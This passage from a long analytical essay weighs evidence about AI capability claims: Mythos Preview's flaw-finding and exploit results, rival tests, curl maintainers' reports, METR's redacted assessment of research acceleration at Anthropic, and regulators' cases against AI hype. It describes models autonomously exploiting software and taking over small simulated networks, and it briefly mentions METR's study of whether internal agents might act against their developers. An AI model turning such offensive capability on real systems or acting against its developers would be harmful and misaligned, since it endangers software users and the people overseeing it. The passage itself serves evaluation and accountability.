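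The fair price for finding the flaw is the total cost of all the runs, because nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. Carlini and colleagues said this themselves, writing that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". An average run cost about $20, so $50 would have paid for about two. If one run in a thousand succeeds, two runs have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Another thousand runs would still have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it, assuming the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed. Their chances were not quite equal, since Anthropic pointed each run at a different file.

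The $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500 on average, although the 27-year-old flaw was the most serious. The wages of the people who ran the search and checked its results would be extra. The $20,000 total is a fairer price than the one that makes the best headline, and about 400 times higher, but a government or a successful criminal gang could still easily afford it.

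### Small models shown the right code

Within days, a counter-example was circulating just as widely. Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes showing eight cheap models, most of them small, the code behind two of Anthropic's examples. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

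The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model identified the whole problem, a second identified part of it, and another classified the code as sound. Fort's prompt had also pointed the models to the relevant kind of arithmetic.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw when he showed it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired version. Only one was right every time, and the 18 runs produced 12 false alarms. At that rate, a search through 10,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) without flaws would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because repaired code looks a lot like flawed code, which makes it an unusually hard test. Still, "eight out of eight" describes only how often the models noticed a real flaw, and a programmer reading their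 reports also needs to know how often those reports are wrong.

Fort called his results an upper bound on what the models would find unaided, and said that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable. He objected that Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive the ability was. People who repeated his result as proof that Mythos was hype went further than he did. If cheap models can find such flaws, withholding one expensive model protects the public less than Anthropic hoped and the danger is more widespread, which gives little support to the view that the threat is overstated.

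### Finding the right place

The obvious objection is that Fort had already done the difficult part by picking out the right piece of code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and then, separately, only the function at fault. It ran each test eight times per model. For the three flagship models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was large:

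| Flaw | Main finding at least partly right, whole file | Main finding at least partly right, function only |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 runs | 24 of 24 runs |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 runs | 16 of 24 runs |

Semgrep concluded that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". This slightly understates how well the models did in its own tests, because the flagship models needed only to be given the right function to find the FreeBSD flaw. But only one of the 16 successes on the OpenBSD flaw was complete.

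Eight runs is also a very small sample. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per run would fail eight times in a row about 66 per cent of the time. Anthropic had needed about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview on the same files, so its test can't show how much better Mythos would have done.

AISLE had already tried to answer the objection. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that doesn't need a person to choose the code. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on a file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its own findings sceptically several times. Fort tested six models with this scanner on the whole FreeBSD file. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in three of three runs, compared with two of eight with Semgrep's plain prompt. The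 harness therefore explains much of the disagreement over the FreeBSD flaw.

Fort then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic review, and his team checked the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainer for that part of the code quickly confirmed one. The models cost less than $100 in all, not counting the time people spent checking. That also isn't the cost of matching what Mythos did, because Fort doesn't claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

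An older public model could apparently find that flaw in the right set-up. The Decoder reports that another security company, Vidoc, got Opus 4.6 to reproduce it in three runs out of three, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Opus 4.6 had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc and Semgrep both knew there was something to find, but Anthropic didn't know that when it paid for a thousand runs. These tests are good evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model that could find such flaws, but they don't show that older models would have found as many for the same money.

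### Two versions and tests that were too easy

None of the sceptics' experiments contradicted Anthropic's claims about exploits. Fort asked his models how they might exploit the FreeBSD flaw but did not have them build a working exploit, and he accepted that doing so might need a leading model. Semgrep's *Mythos* calls exploit generation the model's biggest advance. But early benchmark comparisons seemed to show that OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.5 was about as good.

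Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index, using the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a score the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is quite uncertain.

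Early comparisons did not show the gap, partly because two versions of the model shared the name Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early version, saved before training was complete, which was close to GPT-5.5. The companies in Project Glasswing received a much stronger version in April. Someone who read that "Mythos Preview" had tied with GPT-5.5 could not tell which version the testers had used.

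The other reason is saturation. In CyberGym, a widely used test, models try to crash programs using 1,507 known flaws. About 5 per cent of the flaw descriptions are too vague to follow, so a score near 95 per cent is effectively full marks. Newer tests separated the two models. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved full control with 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 with one or two.

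Epoch AI had to make some judgements of its own. For example, the developers of ExploitGym, another new test, estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 flaws can lead to full control, so the index treats 65 per cent as a perfect score. Epoch AI says its results would hold for any maximum of 50 per cent or more. A more serious limit is that only one benchmark in the index focuses on defence, and the Mythos result on it came from the early version. So although the index provides a lot of evidence about attackers' tools, it provides almost none about whether defenders gain as much.

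The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model has to plan and carry out every step by itself. On a range called "Cooling Tower", the April version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but they are weak evidence for ranking it above the others. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, all three would go to Mythos Preview by luck about 11 per cent of the time. The institute also found that the model could take over simulated company networks, but only if they were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable", as quoted by The Decoder. That result does not show that it could take over a monitored network,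 such as a bank's.

### More flaws at 21 organisations

Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked at real software. It counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 well-known organisations that had used Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

Higher spending could have produced this increase without a better model, so it is weaker evidence of one than it looks. If these organisations spent the same as in 2025, they found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar in May, but if they spent 3.6 times as much, they found no more per dollar than before, and the new model made no difference. Spending certainly rose, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI was paying for similar searches, but nobody has published by how much.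 The fairest test would give an older model the same budget and code.

Some of the organisations' own accounts are more specific. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. The Firefox result is probably the best evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding bugs than earlier models, because Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 on Firefox and reported 112 bugs, all of which turned out to be real. Mythos Preview was searching code in which an older model had already found many of the easier bugs. However, it may have found more simply because the second search was bigger.

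The other reports are vaguer. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models. Amazon's cloud business said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models but gave no figures.

Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in discovery probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious than from finding flaws that others miss. Anyone who has to deal with hundreds of reports would notice the difference.

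### One minor flaw in curl

The most quoted evidence on the other side came from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes a report he received from somebody who had access to the model and ran it on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 further bugs, almost all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

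He also cautioned that the result concerned a single project, and that other AI tools had already scanned the code, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. A later scanner will tend to find fewer flaws even if it is just as good. If two scanners each have an 80 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the first will find about 16 out of 20 and the second only about three more. By itself, the small number of findings could mean that Mythos Preview was no better than its predecessors, or just that curl had very few flaws left to find.

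The next few weeks made the second explanation much less likely. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that curl's next release fixed a record 18 flaws, which people had found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One dated from 2001, so it must have been in the code that Mythos examined. This is better evidence against the model than the low count that critics quoted, because it shows that the scan missed flaws that were there to find.

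On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's scanner had found nothing either. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-zero win. AISLE had an interest in the result, had been scanning curl since 2025, and has not said what the search cost. But Stenberg had announced the other two results before AISLE began this search, and his team decided which reports were valid. On this code, at least, a specialised system found vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had missed.

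Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, but the test covered only one type of flaw, and Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others.

### After the head start

Comparable models reached more people. GPT-5.5 was already on sale in the spring, and sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe had followed. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions about models at that level, but weaker evidence about the April version of Mythos Preview, which was better at building exploits. Anthropic followed it in June with Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better still.

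Later attacks do not show whether the head start was necessary. The South Korean bank attacks relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, so they provide little evidence of what criminals could do with a model of Mythos Preview's class. If a wave of attacks with Mythos-level exploits never comes, Anthropic can say that early repairs prevented it, and critics can say that it was never going to happen. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have found and used if Glasswing's members had not fixed them.

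The clearest effect so far has been on the people who fix software. By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The increase began around March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and came largely from researchers using other AI tools, which is another reason not to attribute the whole rise at the 21 organisations to one model. The reports were also better than they had ever been, so they were harder to dismiss, and Stenberg's wife began to worry about his hours. The team stopped accepting reports for all of July.

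The number of flaws found in curl soon rose again. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws, including one of high severity. Curl had published only two flaws that serious since 2021. If the high-severity flaw was already in the code that summer, every scanner had missed it.

In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorts them as follows:

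| Verdict of curl's team | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the service's reports, 91 per cent identified something that needed fixing, and 11 per cent identified a security flaw. The 11 per cent isn't directly comparable with the one in five that the team accepted in May, because Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

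Curl's maintainers worked hard for several days to check the 45 reports, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Curl struggled to keep up even though it has full-time developers and an unusually careful team. Projects with one unpaid maintainer will receive the same kind of reports. Attackers can run the same scanners on all of this code, so slow repairs give them an advantage.

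## Company records and outside checks

Curl's maintainers could tell which of Anthropic's 45 reports were right because curl's code is public and they know it well. Outsiders can't do the same with an AI company's claims about how capable its unreleased models are, or how much those models speed up its research, because the evidence is in the company's private records. The company also has a financial interest in how people interpret that evidence.

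### Ways to check a claim

| Check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | The same model, tasks and harness | Outsiders can't run an unreleased model |
| Formal proof | A claim that someone can state in exact logical terms | Works only for mathematics and some software |
| Outside testers | The company's permission | The company can limit what they see and publish |
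| Audit | A right to the records and a standard to judge them by | No agreed standard for AI capability exists |
| Legal penalty | A specific false statement and an authority that can demand documents | Usually comes long after the claim |

Formal proof is the kind of evidence that depends least on trust. For example, Anthropic's mathematician claims to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. If he wrote the proof in a language that a proof-checking program can read, the program could test every step, and his employer would not matter. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing it shouldn't. Only Anthropic's records could show how much of the proof Claude had found and how many attempts had failed.

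A claim that AI has made a whole company faster can't be proved this way, and nobody can rerun Anthropic's 2026 without AI to compare. The best available check is to let outsiders examine the records.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assessed AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and led several forecasters to change their dates. Anthropic gave four METR researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, but refused a few requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores.

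METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen before. Several other estimates exist, and they vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
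| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95 per cent interval in the top row is too narrow to use alone. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. Brinsa reports METR as saying that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. In a year, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress at 1.1 times the old rate, which is barely an acceleration, and nearly three years of progress at 2.9 times.

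METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Without them, the results could also reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might be ahead of the trend simply because it was larger, and that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent ones. The later models make a lasting change in pace more likely, but they don't rule out such tuning, because Anthropic scored them on the same internal index.

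METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. It said the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant despite the caveats.

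The guess is only as reliable as the estimate of the total speed-up. If the total is 1.9 times, the gain over the old pace is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace. If the total is 1.1 times, AI's share is a gain of only 8 per cent.

METR also could not calculate the 80 per cent from an experiment, because no control group of Anthropic researchers worked without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

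### Twelve times faster, or twice?

Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect on their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

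Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Let s be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long that work took before AI, and let k be the number of times faster it gets. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85 times. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law.

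| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share gets 6 times faster | If it gets 12 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 3.20 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 5.71 | 10 |

Increasing AI's speed-up from 6-fold to 12-fold makes the company only about 8 per cent faster if AI speeds up half the work, but 43 per cent faster if it speeds up 90 per cent. So the share of work that AI speeds up matters more than the size of the speed-up until the share is very high. A poll about personal productivity doesn't measure this share.

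The formula simplifies by assuming that people keep doing the same mix of work. Anthropic's researchers ran more experiments when experiments became easier to run, and the extra ones may be less valuable. The formula also assumes that the 12-fold figure is accurate, but the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Other measures of productivity have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

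Asking employees what they would give up for AI produces more modest answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would have to mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if all its technical employees worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

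OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff a question of this kind. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's people, or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 per cent of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, a gain of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. If output is instead proportional to computing power, the second answer implies a gain of about 1.4 times. These figures rest on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they are far closer to METR's estimate than to 12.

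### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

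Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the company's redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

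The reason is plausible, because if a particular method is behind the speed-up, a rival could copy it. But a company with weak evidence could give the same reason, so readers can't infer from it what the missing pages contain. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. METR's own description is less clear-cut. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

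People who disagree about the danger made similar complaints. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the danger very seriously, said the debate most urgently needed far more and far better concrete evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Anthropic could make the report easier to check later without helping its rivals now. METR could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, as Anthropic did for the undisclosed flaws that Mythos Preview found. Anthropic could then release the text once other developers have found the same methods.

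Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. They also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which it did not have in the autumn. The pilot was about misbehaviour, though, and describing misbehaviour reveals less about how to build a better model.

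McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A second report will add little if it gives only another headline multiple. Readers would need each model's scores, the date staff could first use it, and the results under different assumptions.

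### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. The public version of Anthropic's risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

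The figure of 1.97 is slightly below two, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In this case Anthropic underclaimed, though critics often accuse it of hype. It had reasons to lean either way, because fast progress appeals to investors before a share sale but can also bring a company closer to the limits in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company's interest in the result is therefore not enough to show which way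 its figures are wrong.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

METR's independence is open to question because it can study a company's records only if the company grants access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to their models. Nobody at METR owned Anthropic shares during the project. One co-author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic while working on it and turned it down. METR has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to withdraw.

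Social ties are harder to regulate. METR said in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mother Jones gives the example of Cotra, who is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board.

METR's record includes some evidence of independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that the report's argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic still invited METR back. That is reassuring about these two organisations, but a company that disliked such a review could choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

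Anthropic compares outside evaluators to bank examiners, and it has said that six METR staff will have "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Mother Jones considers the arrangement far less independent than bank examiners are required to be. A bank can't turn its examiner away or decide what goes into the findings. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings from the public. A regulator could similarly read the evidence that Anthropic redacted without publishing it, which may address McCandlish's worry about rivals.

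Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and debate in Congress. Early versions may require little. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for example, required large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators had been involved in assessing a model's risks, but did not require them to involve any. A rule requiring audits would also have to specify what the auditor measures, because two competent auditors could report 1.1 and 2.9 for the same index.

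### OpenAI's smaller speed-up

On 18 November, two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). It contained more data than the public version of METR's report and found a much smaller change in the pace of progress. Mother Jones called OpenAI's data richer, although the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help:

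| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of attempts to write software for running finished models. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

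Some of the rise in success could come from a change in what people ask for, as OpenAI warned. If researchers gave agents only those two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem but would be less like the work people actually do.

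Although the success rate had doubled, OpenAI's capability index had risen only a little faster than the industry's. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year at OpenAI since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024.

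The two findings are consistent. On the index's S-shaped curve, with the slope used earlier (a = 0.2), a rise from 23 to 46 per cent requires a gain of about five points in capability. At its usual rate, the industry gains that much in four and a half months. OpenAI's success rate took seven months to double, so it could have doubled without any acceleration.

The gap between OpenAI's figure of 17 per cent and METR's 90 per cent is harder to explain. Part of the difference comes from their baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI figure compares OpenAI with the whole industry. If two companies both now gain 16 points a year, one that used to gain 8 has doubled its pace, while one that used to gain 14 is only 14 per cent faster. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, so the choice of comparison matters a lot.

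Averages can also hide a recent change. If OpenAI had gained capability at 14 points a year for 12 months and then at 28 points a year for two months, its average over the 14 months would be 16 points a year. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a 14-month average can't rule it out. METR's estimate relies heavily on models from the latest few months, where such a change would be clearest.

Anthropic may also have accelerated more than OpenAI. To find out, someone would have to calculate both companies' rates on the same index, over the same months, and treat unreleased models the same way for both. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

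OpenAI's figures are no better audited than Anthropic's. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI itself set the goal, defined the term and judged the result. It did warn in the report that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of code and experiments. In November, OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models.

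### When exaggeration is illegal

Regulators, unlike METR, can demand documents and impose penalties. US regulators have already used laws much older than language models against exaggerated claims about AI.

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments when it could not. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when overseas workers were doing it by hand.

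The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against deceptive claims, took action against DoNotPay for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. Another company, Workado, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53 per cent accurate on ordinary text, barely better than chance.

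All four cases depended on facts that an investigator could establish, such as whether people or software completed the purchases and whether the detector reached 98 per cent. It would be much harder to prosecute a company for saying that AI had sped up its research "significantly", or for saying "not yet by a factor of 2" when its best estimate was just under two.

The penalties were also tiny for the leading AI companies. Selling shares to the public increases the legal risk, because investors can sue over false statements in the offering documents if those statements were important to the shares' value. Anthropic was planning its share sale for November, and KSL said it could be the largest in history. Claims about research speed could then matter in court as well as in arguments about safety.

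### Who checks exaggerated danger?

The same laws can apply when someone exaggerates a danger to sell something. In 2019 Office Depot and a software supplier paid $35 million to settle FTC charges over a free computer check-up. The FTC said the program reported signs of malicious software whenever a customer ticked one of four boxes describing common problems, and that shops then sold repairs based on the result. A security company that invented AI attacks to sell protection against them would face a similar legal risk.

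An AI company's warning that its own model is too dangerous to release can also be a sales claim. If the company knew the warning was false, the warning would be as deceptive as any other false claim about a product.

California's 2025 law made it illegal for developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of those models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large companies. The law covers exaggerating risks as well as concealing them. However, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect most forecasts, including inaccurate ones.

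These laws mostly bind companies and people with something to sell. A campaigner who predicts catastrophe and a columnist who insists that AI can't reason both have broad protection under American free-speech law, and neither has to show a regulator any evidence. Checks on their claims are voluntary. Scrutiny by other researchers led MIT Sloan to withdraw its ransomware paper, and the *AI 2027* team chose to grade its own predictions.

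## Chosen examples and public opinion

Most people learn what AI can do from examples that somebody picked, such as a company's demonstration, a screenshot of an absurd answer or a frightened employee's post, rather than from audits or test reports. A genuine example can still badly mislead people about how often such things happen.

### Successes that companies picked

In December 2023 Google released a six-minute video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about what it saw. When the hands made the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, Gemini appeared to recognise the game at once. Google had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. For the game, it showed the model all three gestures together and hinted that they were part of a game. Google disclosed in a note with the video that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but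 did not say there that the spoken conversation had never happened.

Google said the model's answers in the edited video were real. If so, Gemini could interpret photographs with some help, which is a lesser ability than following live video. About a year later, Google and OpenAI both offered systems that could discuss live video. The edited video was misleading about what Gemini could do in 2023, but it was not evidence that the limit would last.

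In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted his post.

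Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it isn't what Weil had claimed. Critics could fairly say that OpenAI had mistaken a literature search for a discovery, but they could not infer from this that models would never solve such a problem. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced a proof for problem 728, and software from the company Harmonic then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", though people had given feedback on a first attempt and similar results already existed.

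Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published something rarer than a success, a count of the failures. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a system on every problem in a large batch:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked as open that the system tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that people graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
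| Correct, and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The other eight of the 13 were already in the literature. A journalist could accurately headline this experiment "AI solves five open problems" or "AI fails on more than 99 per cent of open problems". Feng and colleagues add that the solved problems had probably stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were especially hard.

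The dispute over finding and solving has since moved to harder problems. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, amid accusations of plagiarism from mathematicians. The fact that GPT-5 was mistakenly given credit in 2025 is a reason to check where the ideas in such a proof came from, but it does not establish whether this one was plagiarised.

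### Failures that critics picked

In 2024 the best-known failure of language models was miscounting the r's in "strawberry", with many models giving the answer as two. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so they don't have direct access to a word's spelling. That September OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that could count the letters by spelling the word out.

Models did not stop miscounting letters all at once. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users posted screenshots in which it counted three b's in "blueberry". Its slower reasoning mode generally got such words right, so whether "GPT-5 can't count letters" was true depended on the setting. Marcus, who had put letter counting on his list of failures that summer, was still reprinting the list in 2026, after several newer generations of models had come out.

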